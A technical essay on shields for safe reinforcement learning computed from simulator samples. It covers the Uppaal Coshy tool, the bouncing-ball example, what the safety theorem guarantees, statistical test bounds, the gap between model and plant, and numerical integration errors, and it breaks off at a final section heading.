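# Shields computed from a simulator: what their safety guarantee means on the real system

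## How a shield is computed from simulator samples

A shield is a rule that gives, for each state a machine can be in, the set of actions its controller may take. Engineers combine shields with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually settles on behaviour that collects a high total. Controllers trained this way often perform very well on average, but they have no worst-case guarantee. Penalising accidents in the reward makes them rarer but does not rule them out. A shield restricts the controller to actions that passed a check beforehand, however well or badly it has learned.

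Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought the idea to reinforcement learning. They put the shield either before the learner, where it provides a list of permitted actions at every step, or after the learner, where it replaces any forbidden choice with a permitted one. In either position, the shield can work both during and after training. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, instead classify shielding by when it is introduced. In pre-shielding, the shield is active from the start of training, and the learner picks only from permitted actions. In post-shielding, the shield is added after training and corrects the finished controller's choices. The choice between the two affects performance more than safety. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues compared them on a simulated cruise control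 that has to follow another car closely without hitting it. The controller trained under the shield accumulated a 39% lower penalty than the one that received the shield afterwards, because the latter had learned to rely on actions that the shield then blocked.

Deciding which actions are safe takes planning ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre water tank whose inlet valve, once open, must stay open for three seconds and lets in one to two litres a second. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at full flow add six litres and the outlet may drain nothing in that time. This limit depends on the assumed inflow. If the real valve lets in three litres a second, opening it at 93 litres brings the level to 102, and the tank overflows even though the controller took only permitted actions. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) make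 the same point more generally in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, writing that a shield's guarantee is relative to the model used to compute it and that a shield cannot prevent an accident that depends on something the model leaves out.

### Plant, model, simulator and gap

The *plant* is the real physical system that the controller acts on, here the tank with its actual valve. The *model* is the mathematical description of the plant, including its equations, parameters and noise. The *simulator* is the program meant to compute the model. A *black-box simulator* is one used without looking at its equations. The user gives it a state and an action, and it returns the next state. The *successor* is the state at the next decision.

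The *gap* is the difference between the plant's successor and the simulator's successor for the same state $s$ and action $a$:

$$e(s,a) = f_{\text{plant}}(s,a) - f_{\text{sim}}(s,a).$$

Suppose a simulator computes that a ball dropped from rest is falling at 0.981 m/s after a tenth of a second, and the real ball is falling at 0.970 m/s. The difference of 0.011 m/s may arise because the model describes the real system badly or because the simulator computes the model inaccurately.

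### The bouncing ball

Brorholt and colleagues illustrate their method with a ball that a player has to keep bouncing. Its state is a pair $(p, v)$, where $p$ is its height in metres and $v$ is its upward velocity in metres per second. The ball starts at rest between 7 and 10 m. In the air, $p' = v$ and $v' = -9.81$. When the ball hits the ground, its velocity changes sign and its speed is multiplied by a random factor, uniformly distributed between 0.85 and 0.97.

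Every 0.1 s the player either hits the ball from above or leaves it alone. A hit has an effect only if the ball is at 4 m or higher. If the ball is falling at 4 m/s or less, the hit makes it fall at exactly 4 m/s; if it is falling faster, the hit does nothing. If the ball is rising at speed $v$, the hit sends it down at a random speed between $0.9v+4$ and $v+4$. The ball counts as dead once it is within 1 cm of the ground and moving at 1 m/s or less, and the safety property is that this never happens. Each hit adds a one-point penalty, so a controller that only minimizes the penalty will hit as rarely as it can.

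If a ball at 4.5 m, rising at 5 m/s, is given the weakest hit, it moves down at 8.5 m/s and climbs back to 5.9 m even with the weakest rebound. If it is left alone, the same weak rebound takes it to only 4.2 m. A ball must leave the ground at 8.86 m/s to reach 4 m, and once it leaves more slowly than that, no later action can save it, though it may keep bouncing for some time before it counts as dead. In *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems*, the master's thesis from which the method grew, Brorholt (2022) observes in a simulated run that the ball is lost long before the violation occurs. A useful shield therefore has to keep the ball out of states from which it can no longer be saved.

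### From simulator runs to a finite game

In general, a state is a list of $k$ numbers in a bounded region $S$. The controller picks one of finitely many actions, the system runs for one control period $P$, and the controller picks again. The model gives a probability density $T(s,a)(s')$, which is positive wherever $s'$ is a possible successor of $s$ under $a$. The safety property is a set of states $\varphi$. Because $S$ contains infinitely many states, the method cannot check each one, so it first divides $S$ into a grid of equal boxes called *cells*. Each side of a cell of width $\gamma$ is a half-open interval $[i\gamma, (i+1)\gamma)$, so every state $s$ belongs to exactly one cell, written $[s]$. At a width of 0.01, the ball's grid has about 3.6 million cells.

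The next step is to find out which cells can follow which. The exact *transition relation* has an arrow from cell $C$ to cell $C'$ under action $a$ whenever at least one state in $C$ has at least one possible successor in $C'$. Write $R_a(s)$ for the set of possible successors of $s$ under $a$, the states at which the density $T(s,a)$ is positive. Then:

$$C \xrightarrow{a} C' \quad\text{if and only if}\quad R_a(s) \cap C' \neq \emptyset \ \text{ for some } s \in C.$$

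This step discards probabilities, so an outcome that is very rare in the model produces the same arrow as one that is nearly certain.

Computing this relation exactly is hard even for the ball. Brorholt tried to derive a formula for it in his thesis, but when the ball could touch the ground within the period, the algebra program Maple returned intermediate expressions hundreds of lines long. For nonlinear motion with, for example, trigonometric functions, no algorithm can determine the relation in every case. Reachability tools instead compute a set of cells that is guaranteed to include every successor but may include others. Brorholt and colleagues needed 41 hours to compute a shield for the ball with one such tool, JuliaReach.

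Sampling took 19 minutes on the same grid. Brorholt and colleagues call it the "barbaric method", a name they credit to the computer scientist Oded Maler. For each cell $C$ and each action $a$ the algorithm does the following:

1. It places $n$ evenly spaced points along each dimension of the cell, which makes $n^k$ starting states.
2. It applies the action to each starting state and runs the simulator for one control period.
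3. It looks up the cell in which each run ends and adds that cell to the list of successors of $C$ under $a$.

A cell goes on the list if at least one run ends in it, but not if runs only pass through it. As Brorholt points out in the thesis, the ball may therefore pass through a forbidden cell between two decisions without affecting the shield. With four points per dimension and two actions, the ball's fine grid requires about 115 million short simulations.

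A single simulator run produces only one of the possible random outcomes. To account for the others, the algorithm can sample the random quantity as if it were another dimension of the state, or use its worst-case value if that is known. For the ball, Brorholt and colleagues use the outcome that leaves it the least energy, which is a rebound factor of 0.85 and the weakest hit.

### Solving the game

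The list of arrows defines a *safety game*. The controller picks an action, then an adversary picks any recorded successor cell, and the controller loses if play ever reaches a cell that is not entirely safe. The adversary represents everything the controller cannot decide, including the random rebound and the exact position of the state inside its cell.

The *winning region* $W$ consists of the cells from which the controller can stay safe for ever. Write $W_0$ for the cells that lie wholly inside $\varphi$. Then $W$ is the largest set of cells that satisfies

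$$W = W_0 \cap \{\, C \mid \exists a\ \forall C' :\ C \xrightarrow{a} C' \Rightarrow C' \in W \,\}.$$

In words, a cell belongs to $W$ if it is safe now and has at least one action whose successors all belong to $W$. This definition is circular, so the program computes $W$ with a loop. It starts with $W_0$ and removes every cell in which each action has some successor outside the current set. Removing those cells may leave others without a safe action, so the program repeats the pass until it removes nothing. The loop must end because there are finitely many cells and the set never grows. Its result is the *fixed point* of the equation.

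The shield follows directly. For each cell it permits the actions whose successors all stay in the winning region:

$$\sigma(C) = \{\, a \mid \forall C' :\ C \xrightarrow{a} C' \Rightarrow C' \in W \,\}.$$

Every cell in $W$ has at least one permitted action, by construction. No safe strategy for this finite game permits more actions, so the learner has as much freedom as possible. For the ball, the shield permits either both actions or neither in most of the grid, and only a hit in a fairly small area between those two regions. At run time, the computer only has to find the cell that contains the measured state and look up its permitted actions.

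A ball at 0.5 m, falling at 9 m/s, shows why the loop has to look several steps ahead. The ball is too low to hit, so both actions have the same effect. It reaches the ground after 0.054 s at 9.53 m/s. With the best rebound, it leaves at 9.24 m/s and climbs to about 4.4 m, where the player may be able to hit it. With the worst, it leaves at 8.10 m/s and climbs to 3.3 m, and the player can never hit it again. Neither successor is close to being dead, but because the adversary may choose the worst rebound, the cell that contains this state is outside the winning region.

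### Theorem 1, and what sampling does to it

Brorholt and colleagues show in their Theorem 1 that if a strategy is safe in the exact finite game, then finding the cell that contains the current state and following the strategy for that cell is safe for the model.

Suppose the current state $s$ lies in a cell of $W$, the controller takes a permitted action $a$, and the model moves to $s'$. That move has positive density, so the exact relation contains the arrow from $[s]$ to $[s']$. The shield permits $a$ only if every arrow under $a$ leads into $W$, so $[s']$ is in $W$. Cells in $W$ lie entirely inside $\varphi$, so $s'$ is safe, and the same argument applies to the next step. The theorem requires the initial state to be inside $W$, and it covers only the model's states at decision times, not the plant's.

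The argument requires an exact relation, with an arrow for every move the model can make, but a sampled relation has arrows only for the moves that occurred in some run. Suppose the ball starts in the cell with heights from 5.00 to 5.02 m and upward velocities from 3.00 to 3.02 m/s, and is left alone for one period. Its height changes by $0.1v - 0.049$ and its velocity by $-0.981$, and the possible end states spread over four cells of the grid. A single run from the middle of the cell reaches only one of them. More starting points reveal more, and in free flight the four corners are enough. But when some states in a cell reach the ground within the period and others do not, the successors scatter much more widely, and a finite set of starting points may miss a cell that the ball can reach.

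Missing arrows can only make the shield too permissive. Each one removes one of the adversary's possible replies, so the loop keeps every cell in the sampled game that it keeps in the exact game. The sampled winning region therefore contains the exact one, and the sampled shield permits every action that the exact shield permits, and possibly others. This assumes that the simulator computes the model correctly; otherwise the list may also contain cells that the model could never reach. A missed successor matters only if it lies outside $W$, because the shield may then permit an action that takes the system to a state from which nothing is certain to keep it safe, possibly one for which the table has no permitted action.

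Brorholt and colleagues therefore describe the sampled strategy as "not necessarily safe". Most of the shields they computed still passed simulated tests without a violation, and they give two reasons why the strategy may work well. First, sampling can bring the relation close to the exact one. Second, the shield treats every state in a cell as if it could have the successors of any other state in that cell, and this added caution often makes up for a small omission. These are reasons to expect few errors, but they do not restore the premise of the theorem.

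### Uppaal Coshy

Early shields required custom code for each system. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) automated the procedure inside Uppaal, a long-established program for modelling and verifying timed systems. The user specifies the property to enforce and the grid, and the tool returns a set of safe actions for each cell, according to UPPAAL's *Syntax of Controller Synthesis*. The grid for the ball had 1,300 intervals of velocity, 550 of height and two modes (in the air, or stopped), for a total of 1.43 million cells. Coshy produced the shield in 218 seconds. A second program then merged neighbouring cells with the same permitted actions into 2,972 larger boxes, which made the shield small enough for an embedded device.

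Automation changed some details of the method. Coshy lets the simulator draw random outcomes instead of sampling them evenly as an extra dimension, because random behaviour proved difficult to detect automatically in Uppaal's rich modelling language. It repeats each run only as many times as the user asks, so a rare bad rebound may never come up. It also accepts systems whose decisions come at irregular intervals, by running the simulation until the controller next has a choice.

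The user decides how Coshy treats states outside the grid, such as a ball falling faster than the grid covers. Coshy can count all such states as safe, count them all as unsafe, determine their safety by sampling beyond the grid, or stop with an error, which is the default. The user also chooses which variables go into the grid. Coshy starts every simulation with the omitted variables at their initial values. This is harmless for a counter that only adds up costs, but according to Uppaal's documentation, omitting variables that affect safety may produce an invalid strategy.

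## What the published guarantees cover

Four steps separate the table that a program like Coshy produces from the plant that the table protects. The program solves a *sampled game*, which approximates the *exact game*, which has an arrow for every move the simulator can make. The exact game is a coarser version of the simulator, the simulator approximates the model's equations, and the model approximates the plant. A claim that the plant is safe depends on all four steps, and the published work supports some much better than others.

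| Step | What can go wrong | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled game to exact game | The sampling misses a successor cell, so the shield permits too much | Tests in simulation, no theorem |
| Exact game to simulator | Nothing, if the run starts inside the winning region | Theorem 1 |
| Simulator to model | The program computes the equations inaccurately | An assumption |
| Model to plant | The equations, parameters or noise do not match the machine | An assumption |

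Brorholt and colleagues state Theorem 1 for the model, but its proof requires only that every possible move have an arrow. The theorem therefore holds for whatever transition function the arrows describe. If the arrows come from a simulator, it applies to that simulator. In the paper on Coshy, Brorholt and colleagues state that every arrow in the sampled game also belongs to the exact game, "assuming the simulator is numerically sound".

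### Tests in simulation

In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues measured what share of the bouncing ball's moves the sampled game contains. They drew 100 million random states, with heights up to 15 m and speeds up to 15 m/s, and simulated one control period from each under a random action. Then they checked whether the game contained the resulting move. With three sample points per dimension, it did in more than 99% of cases for every cell width up to 1. Adding sample points raised this share more than shrinking the cells did.

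If the game lacked the remaining 1% of moves, it would lack about twelve in every 120-second run of 1,200 decisions, assuming the run visited the same mix of states. Only omissions that concern cells outside the winning region are harmful, and the experiment did not show how many of these there are.

Brorholt and colleagues tested safety by letting an agent choose at random among the permitted actions for a million episodes. They chose a random agent because a trained one may have learned to avoid danger by itself, and would then rarely test the shield. Where no episode ended in a violation, they computed a 99% confidence interval for the probability that an episode is safe. The interval was [99.9995%, 100%] for every shield they tested on three of their models: a cruise control, an oil pump and a DC-DC converter, a circuit that turns 10 volts into 15.

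One of the eight sampled shields for the ball, computed with cells of width 0.02 and two sample points per dimension, allowed an unsafe run in testing. Using four points per dimension on the same grid took only 24 seconds longer, and the resulting shield passed the test.

A shield can pass the test even when the exact game has no safe strategy, as the converter results show. At a cell width of 0.05, the shield computed from two points per dimension passed. With three or four points, the program found more arrows, and the converter's starting state fell outside the winning region. The exact game contains all of those arrows and possibly others, so it has no safe strategy from the starting state on this grid. Theorem 1 therefore does not guarantee the safety of the shield that passed. That shield could pass because each step of a simulated run leads to one random successor, whereas the adversary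 in the game may always pick the worst one.

A random agent can be an easier test of a shield than a learning agent. In the Coshy paper, Brorholt and colleagues note that a random player under the shield hits the ball more often than necessary. Each hit adds energy, which tends to keep the ball away from the edge of the winning region. A learner penalized for every hit has an incentive to let the ball lose energy and move closer to that edge, where a missing arrow matters most.

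The test of Coshy used a strategy trained to minimize cost under the shield. In 10,000 simulated runs of 120 seconds each, this strategy never lost the ball, and Uppaal returned a 99% confidence interval of [0, 0.00053] for its probability of doing so. A strategy trained on cost alone, without a shield, never hit the ball and lost it in all 10,000 runs. The confidence interval applies only to the one shielded strategy tested, whereas Theorem 1 covers every controller that obeys the shield.

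### The zero-failure bound

Both evaluations use *statistical model checking*, which estimates the probability of a violation by running many simulations. *Statistical Model Checking for Priced Timed Automata* (2012) explains that simulation cannot give complete confidence in a result but can bound the probability of error.

When no run fails, the bound is easy to derive. Suppose each run violates the safety property with the same unknown probability $p$, independently of the others. Then $N$ runs are all safe with probability $(1-p)^N$. A two-sided 99% interval allows an error of 0.5% on each side, so its upper end is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have a probability of only 0.005:

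$$(1-p)^N = 0.005 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.005^{1/N} \approx \frac{\ln 200}{N} \approx \frac{5.3}{N}.$$

This is the zero-failure case of the Clopper-Pearson method, which UPPAAL uses, according to its *Confidence Intervals*. The method is conservative, and *Verifying Requirements* says it guarantees that the interval contains the true probability in at least the stated share of cases.

For 10,000 runs the formula gives 0.00053, which is the figure for Coshy. For a million runs it gives 0.0000053, which means an episode is safe with a probability of at least 99.9995%. This matches the intervals for the cruise control, the pump and the converter.

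Two published figures do not match the reported number of runs. For the ball, the 2023 paper gives an interval of [99.9999%, 100%], which is tighter than a million clean episodes allow. Even with generous rounding, it would take about 3.5 million. Either Brorholt and colleagues ran more episodes for the ball than the text mentions, or the figure is a mistake. In the Coshy paper, a table caption describes the shields for four models as at least 99.47% safe, which is what 1,000 clean runs would support, but the text reports 10,000, which would support 99.947%. Neither discrepancy casts doubt on the clean runs themselves, but such numbers are worth recomputing before relying on them.

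The test result depends on the length of each run as well as the number of runs. UPPAAL's *Syntax of Statistical Queries* shows that a query sets a time limit, such as 120 seconds, within which the program looks for the event, so $p$ is the probability per run of that length. A year of continuous play contains 262,800 stretches of 120 seconds. If each stretch carried the largest risk compatible with a million clean episodes, and the stretches were independent, the player would have about a 75% chance of losing the ball within the year. The test cannot rule out a risk this high, though the true risk may be lower. Where its premise holds, Theorem 1 covers runs of any length.

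### Why more runs do not help with the plant

All of these runs use the same model that produced the shield. The test takes every successor from the same equations, parameters and noise, so it repeats any error they contain. Write $p_{\text{model}}$ for the probability of a violation in the model and $p_{\text{plant}}$ for the probability on the plant. Then

$$p_{\text{plant}} = p_{\text{model}} + (p_{\text{plant}} - p_{\text{model}}).$$

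More simulated runs narrow the interval around the first term and leave the second exactly as unknown as before.

Suppose the real ball keeps only 75% of its speed when it bounces, while the model assumes at least 85%. If the player does not hit a ball released at 7 m, it rebounds to at least 5.1 m in the model. The real ball reaches only 3.9 m, just below the minimum height at which the player can hit it, so it is lost after one bounce. Adding more simulated runs would not expose this failure, because none can contain such a bounce.

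Simulated runs can be misleading even if the real system stays within the range that the model allows. The model draws a new rebound factor at every bounce, so weak bounces are mixed with strong ones, whereas a worn ball might return 86% of its speed every time. The exact game covers this ball because its adversary may choose 0.86 at every bounce. In the simulated runs, the probability that all twenty bounces in a given series have factors below 0.87 is about 3 in 10 quadrillion, so even a million episodes almost certainly contain no such series. The sampled shield may well protect the worn ball too, since Brorholt and colleagues built it with the worst rebound, but simulated episodes without safety violations are hardly evidence of that.

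The safety guarantee still depends on the model even when the shield is computed more rigorously. The reachability tool JuliaReach includes every successor state that is possible in the model, though it may add impossible ones. A shield that is safe for this larger set is also safe for the possible successors, so the conclusion of Theorem 1 holds, and the results table lists the JuliaReach shield as "safe by construction".

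This rigour made the result slow to compute and more conservative. JuliaReach divides each control period into small time steps. With steps of 0.002 seconds, it took 24 and a half hours and produced a game in which the ball's starting state was unsafe. Getting a usable shield required steps of 0.001 seconds, a hundred per control period, and took 41 hours. On the coarser grid, with cells of width 0.02, the tool could not prove that any safe strategy existed. The ball is a favourable case for such tools because its motion between bounces follows linear equations.

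The finished JuliaReach shield largely agreed with the sampled one and was slightly stricter. This is better evidence for the sampling than the clean episodes, because it compares the shields state by state, while the episodes test only the states that a random player happens to visit. But JuliaReach used the same description of the ball, with no air resistance and the same range for the rebound factor. It treats the factor as an unknown value in that range instead of a random one, so its shield doesn't depend on the probabilities but still depends on the range. A ball that keeps 75% of its speed when it bounces is outside that range, so it violates an assumption behind both shields.

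### How the papers word their claims

The abstract of the 2023 paper describes the game as coming from samples of the "true transition function". Here "true" refers to the model's own transition function, as opposed to its finite approximation in the game. All the samples came from simulations, though the phrase could suggest that they came from a real machine.

The abstract claims only statistical guarantees for the sampling step and states that "hard safety guarantees are out of reach". The workflow description is less cautious about the real system. It ends with a learned strategy that "can then be used in the real world" or evaluated by statistical model checking, but the workflow has no step that compares the model with the real system. Two of the case studies, the converter and the pump, are industrial, but their experiments ran on models of the equipment and don't provide the separate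 evidence that a hardware test would.

Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that shielding needs a model to guarantee safety during learning. They consider this requirement realistic because engineers typically derive such models from physical laws, and the method lets them express what they do not know as probabilities.

The second reason is partly right. An engineer who is unsure of the rebound can widen its range, and a shield computed from the exact game then covers every value in it. But physical laws describe how the ball flies, while the limits on its rebound depend on the particular ball and floor, and the paper cites no measurements for them. The method can therefore handle uncertainty once someone has bounded it correctly, but the defence does not show that anyone has done so for a given plant.

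Some kinds of uncertainty also leave the theorem with nothing to cover. Normally distributed noise has no upper or lower limit, so if it affects every state variable, every action has some chance of leading to an unsafe cell. The exact game then has an arrow to that cell from every cell, and its winning region is empty. Coshy still accepts unbounded noise because it records only the outcomes that occur in its runs. A shield for such a model exists only because the sampling missed rare outcomes, so any claim about its safety has to be statistical.

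A later theorem, in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2024), uses the word "system" in a way that can cause a similar misunderstanding. The paper computes the shield in new coordinates that fit the motion better. For the ball, it replaces height with mechanical energy, which stays constant in free flight ($E = 9.81p + \tfrac{1}{2}v^2$ for a mass of 1 kg). This shrinks the grid from 520,000 cells to 650 and cuts the computation time from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds.

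Let $f$ be the function that converts an old state into a new one. To find the successors of a new state $t$, the method converts it back, applies the model's successor function $\delta$ and converts the result forward again:

$$\delta_T(t,a) = f\big(\delta(f^{-1}(t), a)\big).$$

If several old states correspond to the same $t$, the method follows all of them. By the theorem, a shield that is safe for the cells in the new coordinates is also safe in the old ones, where the controller looks up the cell of $f(s)$. Brorholt and colleagues write that "the guarantees of the shield transfer to the original system".

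The paper defines a system as sets of states and actions with a successor function, so the "original system" is the model before the change of coordinates, and the theorem transfers the guarantee from one description of the model to another. The theorem also assumes the exact successors of each cell, whereas the implementation still samples them. The experiments compare grid sizes, computing times and the performance of trained controllers over 1,000 episodes, but the paper does not report how many safety violations occurred under the new shields.

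Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) use the strongest wording, promising "absolute safety guarantees" for groups of machines in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*. They contrast their method with earlier ones that look only a few steps ahead or require the machines to communicate while they operate. In that comparison, "absolute" means that the guarantee has no time limit. Their theorems assume a finite set of states and a given list of transitions, so they involve no sampling error, but they also don't cover how the list was obtained.

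In Brorholt and colleagues' example of ten cars driving in a line, the safety guarantee depends on an assumption about other cars. The leading car drives freely, and each of the other nine has a shield that must prevent it from hitting the car in front. No such shield exists for a car that may be hit from behind, because a collision stops both cars and the damaged car can then no longer control its distance to the car ahead. Each shield therefore assumes that the car behind will not cause a collision, which that car's own shield guarantees. This argument is sound in the model, but on a road, a single unshielded car joining the line would break the assumption for the car in front of it.

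Of the shielding works discussed so far, the review by Könighofer and colleagues is the most explicit about the difference between model and plant, stating that the guarantee is relative to the model. The 2023 paper by Brorholt and colleagues states the assumption and defends it, but does not discuss what happens to the shield if the assumption is false. The Coshy paper adds the condition on the simulator's arithmetic and recommends its compact shields for embedded devices, but does not mention the difference between model and plant. Neither does the paper on transformed coordinates.

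## Numerical errors inside the simulator

The Coshy paper (Brorholt et al.) does not define what makes a simulator "numerically sound". Its claim about the sampled game holds only if every simulated run ends in a cell that the model's equations can also reach. A simulator with small errors can still meet this condition if the errors never move an end state into a cell that the equations cannot reach.

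Write $f_{\text{model}}(s,a)$ for the exact solution of the model's equations after one control period, with the random outcomes held fixed. The gap then splits into two parts:

$$e(s,a) = \underbrace{f_{\text{plant}}(s,a) - f_{\text{model}}(s,a)}_{\text{model error}} + \underbrace{f_{\text{model}}(s,a) - f_{\text{sim}}(s,a)}_{\text{numerical error}}$$

The numerical error is the only part of the gap between the simulator and the plant that an engineer can bound without measuring the plant, because it depends on the equations and the program, which the engineer already has. Bounding the model error requires measurements of how the plant actually moves.

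### Which method UPPAAL uses

Most simulators cannot solve their equations exactly, so they advance the state in small time steps. The simplest method, Euler's, assumes that the state keeps changing at its current rate for a whole step of length $h$. Runge-Kutta methods evaluate the rate at several points within the step, which usually makes them far more accurate. An adaptive version also shortens the step when its estimate of the error is too large.

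UPPAAL's numerical integration method depends on the version. According to UPPAAL's *Options Menu*, versions 4.1.3 to 4.1.26, except 4.1.20, use Euler's method with a fixed step. Versions 4.1.20 and 5.0.0 and the Stratego releases use an adaptive Runge-Kutta method. UPPAAL's *Changelog* lists the Coshy prototype of July 2025 as a build on version 5.1.0, so Coshy very probably uses the adaptive method too.

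The user can set the smallest time step, a bound on the local error and a bound on the error that accumulates per unit of model time. The options page gives no default values for these settings, and the UPPAAL query that produces a shield contains only the safety property and the grid. Reproducing or judging a shield therefore requires the program version and the integration settings as well as the query.

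The error bound set in a simulator's options is a target for the integrator and doesn't guarantee that the actual error stays within it. Adaptive methods estimate their own error by assuming that motion is smooth, so the estimate may be wrong when an object bounces.

### A falling ball under Euler's method

The ball shows how large the error can get. In each step, Euler's method computes

$$p_{n+1} = p_n + h v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - 9.81h.$$

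The velocity is exact because gravity is constant. The height is not, because the program uses the velocity from the start of the step, while the ball is already slowing down or falling faster. After $N = P/h$ steps, the simulated height is

$$p_N = p_0 + Pv_0 - 9.81h^2\,\frac{N(N-1)}{2} = \Big(p_0 + Pv_0 - \frac{9.81P^2}{2}\Big) + \frac{9.81hP}{2}.$$

The bracketed expression is the exact solution, so the simulated ball is too high by $9.81hP/2$. With $h = 0.01$ s and $P = 0.1$ s, the error is 0.0049 m, about a quarter of the width of a cell in Coshy's grid.

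A quarter of a cell may or may not change the game. Take the earlier cell with heights from 5.00 to 5.02 m and upward velocities from 3.00 to 3.02 m/s, and leave the ball alone for one period:

| Step $h$ (s) | Height error (m) | End heights (m) | Height cells reached (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 0 | 5.251 to 5.273 | 5.24–5.26 and 5.26–5.28 |
| 0.005 | 0.0025 | 5.253 to 5.275 | 5.24–5.26 and 5.26–5.28 |
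| 0.01 | 0.0049 | 5.256 to 5.278 | 5.24–5.26 and 5.26–5.28 |
| 0.02 | 0.0098 | 5.261 to 5.283 | 5.26–5.28 and 5.28–5.30 |

With a step of 0.01 s, the program finds the right cells from this starting cell despite the numerical error. With a step of 0.02 s, it misses the lower cells, which the model's ball can reach, and adds higher ones that the ball can't reach. More starting points would not add the missing arrows, because every run has the same upward error.

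A better integrator removes this error. During free flight the height is a quadratic function of time, so any Runge-Kutta method of second order or higher reproduces it exactly, apart from rounding. Simulating the ball doesn't require an integrator, since Brorholt and colleagues give formulas for its flight and the time of its next bounce in the 2023 paper, but most machines that need a simulated shield have no such formulas.

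### Why the direction of an error matters more than its size

Euler's method makes the ball's height too large, which adds $9.81^2h^2/2$ joules per kilogram to its energy in every step. With $h = 0.01$, this amounts to 4.9 cm of height per second of flight. A ball dropped from 7 m with the strongest possible rebound spends about 2.35 s in the air before it reaches its next peak. In that time it gains 11.5 cm from the numerical error, more than a quarter of the 41 cm it should lose in the bounce.

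If the program updates the velocity first and uses the new value to update the height, the error has the same size but the opposite sign. The simulated ball is then 0.0049 m too low after each period and steadily loses energy.

For keeping the ball in play, an error that gives the simulated ball too little energy is much less harmful than one that gives it too much. Too little energy makes the shield require a hit slightly earlier than necessary, which reduces performance somewhat, while too much may lead it to let the player wait until the real ball can no longer reach 4 m. Even a large error in the cautious direction can leave the shield safe, whereas a small one in the other direction can make it unsafe at the edge of the winning region. Tests in the same simulator won't reveal the problem, because the ball in the test gains the same extra energy.

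Which direction of numerical error is cautious depends on the safety property. Brorholt and colleagues also computed a shield that treats leaving the grid as unsafe, and it forbids hitting the ball when the ball is already moving very fast. At this upper limit, an error is dangerous if it gives the simulated ball too little energy. If a property has both an upper and a lower limit, such as the requirement that a tank neither overflow nor run dry, no direction of error is cautious at both limits.

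### Detecting the bounce

Errors during smooth motion are often small compared with errors at *events*, the moments when the motion changes abruptly. A ball falling at 10 m/s moves 0.1 m in a 0.01 s step, so if it starts the step just above the ground, it ends 0.1 m below the ground, a distance of five cells.

The direction of the error depends on how the program handles a ball that has passed below the ground. Suppose the ball reaches the ground at 10.4 m/s and has the weakest rebound, with a factor of 0.85. In the model it leaves the ground at 8.84 m/s and climbs to 3.98 m, just short of the 4 m needed for a hit, so the player can never hit it again. In the simulator it may continue falling for a full step, reaching 10.5 m/s and a height of −0.104 m. If the program has a line of code that puts the ball back at ground level before reversing its velocity, the ball climbs to 4.06 m and stays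 above 4 m for about 0.2 s, long enough for the player to hit it. Without that line, the ball starts its rebound below the ground and climbs to only 3.95 m.

Leaving the ball below the ground can also cause repeated bounces. After the reversal it moves up at 8.92 m/s, but it is still at −0.015 m at the end of the next step. A program that reverses the velocity whenever the height is zero or less will then send it down again. The usual fix is to reverse the velocity only if the ball is moving down.

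Numerical errors can also make a simulated ball fall through the surface it should bounce on. Modelon's *Workshop 4.3* (2022), a training exercise from a simulation software company, has the user simulate a bouncing ball for 2 s and then for 3 s. At some point after 2.5 s, the ball falls through the table. Such errors tend to appear late in a run because the bounces get shorter, until the ball takes off and lands again between two of the program's checks for contact.

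A shield computation starts a run in every cell, so it reaches states with short bounces. A ball that leaves the ground at less than 0.49 m/s lands again within one control period. Brorholt and colleagues' formula for the exact relation assumes at most one bounce per period. This assumption is harmless here because such a slow ball is lost anyway.

A simulated ball that falls through the floor could do more harm, depending on how Coshy treats states outside its grid, which starts at a height of zero for the ball. If the user counts all those states as safe, as for one of the two published ball shields, a ball that sinks through the floor counts as safe forever. By default, Coshy stops with an error, which would reveal the problem. Nothing in the paper suggests that this problem affected the published shield.

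UPPAAL requires the model to react as soon as a complicated condition holds, such as a height reaching zero, but it does not compute when that happens. The accuracy of a bounce therefore presumably depends on the integration step. A condition that requires an exact value, such as a clock reading of exactly 3.14, may not hold at any step, so the user has to replace the value with a small interval. The changelog also lists repairs to earlier versions, including a 2012 fix for a rounding error that could produce infinitely many events in a finite time.

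Standard test problems can reveal such faults before anyone computes a shield. Körner presents a benchmark for event handling, with a bouncing ball, an electrical circuit and a pendulum as test cases, and provides sample solutions for comparison.

### Contact forces in physics engines

Physics engines, the general-purpose programs used to simulate robots and vehicles, often have no explicit rule for a bounce. One common approach lets two bodies overlap slightly and pushes them apart with a force that grows with the overlap, like a stiff spring. The rebound then depends on the stiffness, the damping and the time step.

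Suppose a 1 kg ball hits the ground at 10 m/s, and the spring has a stiffness of 100,000 N/m and no damping. According to the equations, the ball sinks about 3 cm and leaves at 10 m/s after 0.01 s. With a step of 0.001 s and the velocity updated first, the simulated result is almost right. With a step of 0.01 s, the ball sinks 10 cm before the spring has any effect. The force is then 10,000 N, and because it acts for a full step, the ball leaves at about 91 m/s.

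An error this large is easy to notice, but a moderately coarse step might change the effective rebound factor by only a few per cent. That change could go unnoticed, even though the winning region depends on the rebound factor.

### Simulators that give different results on identical runs

Some simulators return different successors for the same state, action and random seed. If several processor threads add the same numbers in a varying order, the last digits of the result vary too. A program that ties its step length to the computer's clock may take longer steps on a busy machine.

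An event can turn a difference in the last digit into a large one. If a ball is rising at 2 m/s at a height of exactly 4 m, a hit sends it down at 5.8 m/s or more. If rounding puts the ball slightly below 4 m, the hit misses and the ball keeps rising. The same query can therefore produce different arrows if rounding differs between runs, and $f_{\text{sim}}(s,a)$ no longer has a single value.

An easy test for variation between runs is to repeat the same state, action and seed many times and compare every digit. A fixed step and a single thread often remove the variation. If it remains, the game must include every outcome, and repeated runs may not find them all. Brorholt and colleagues had Coshy simulate each starting state 20 times for the converter and once for the ball. Twenty runs have a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) of missing an outcome that occurs in 5% of runs.

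### Halving the step

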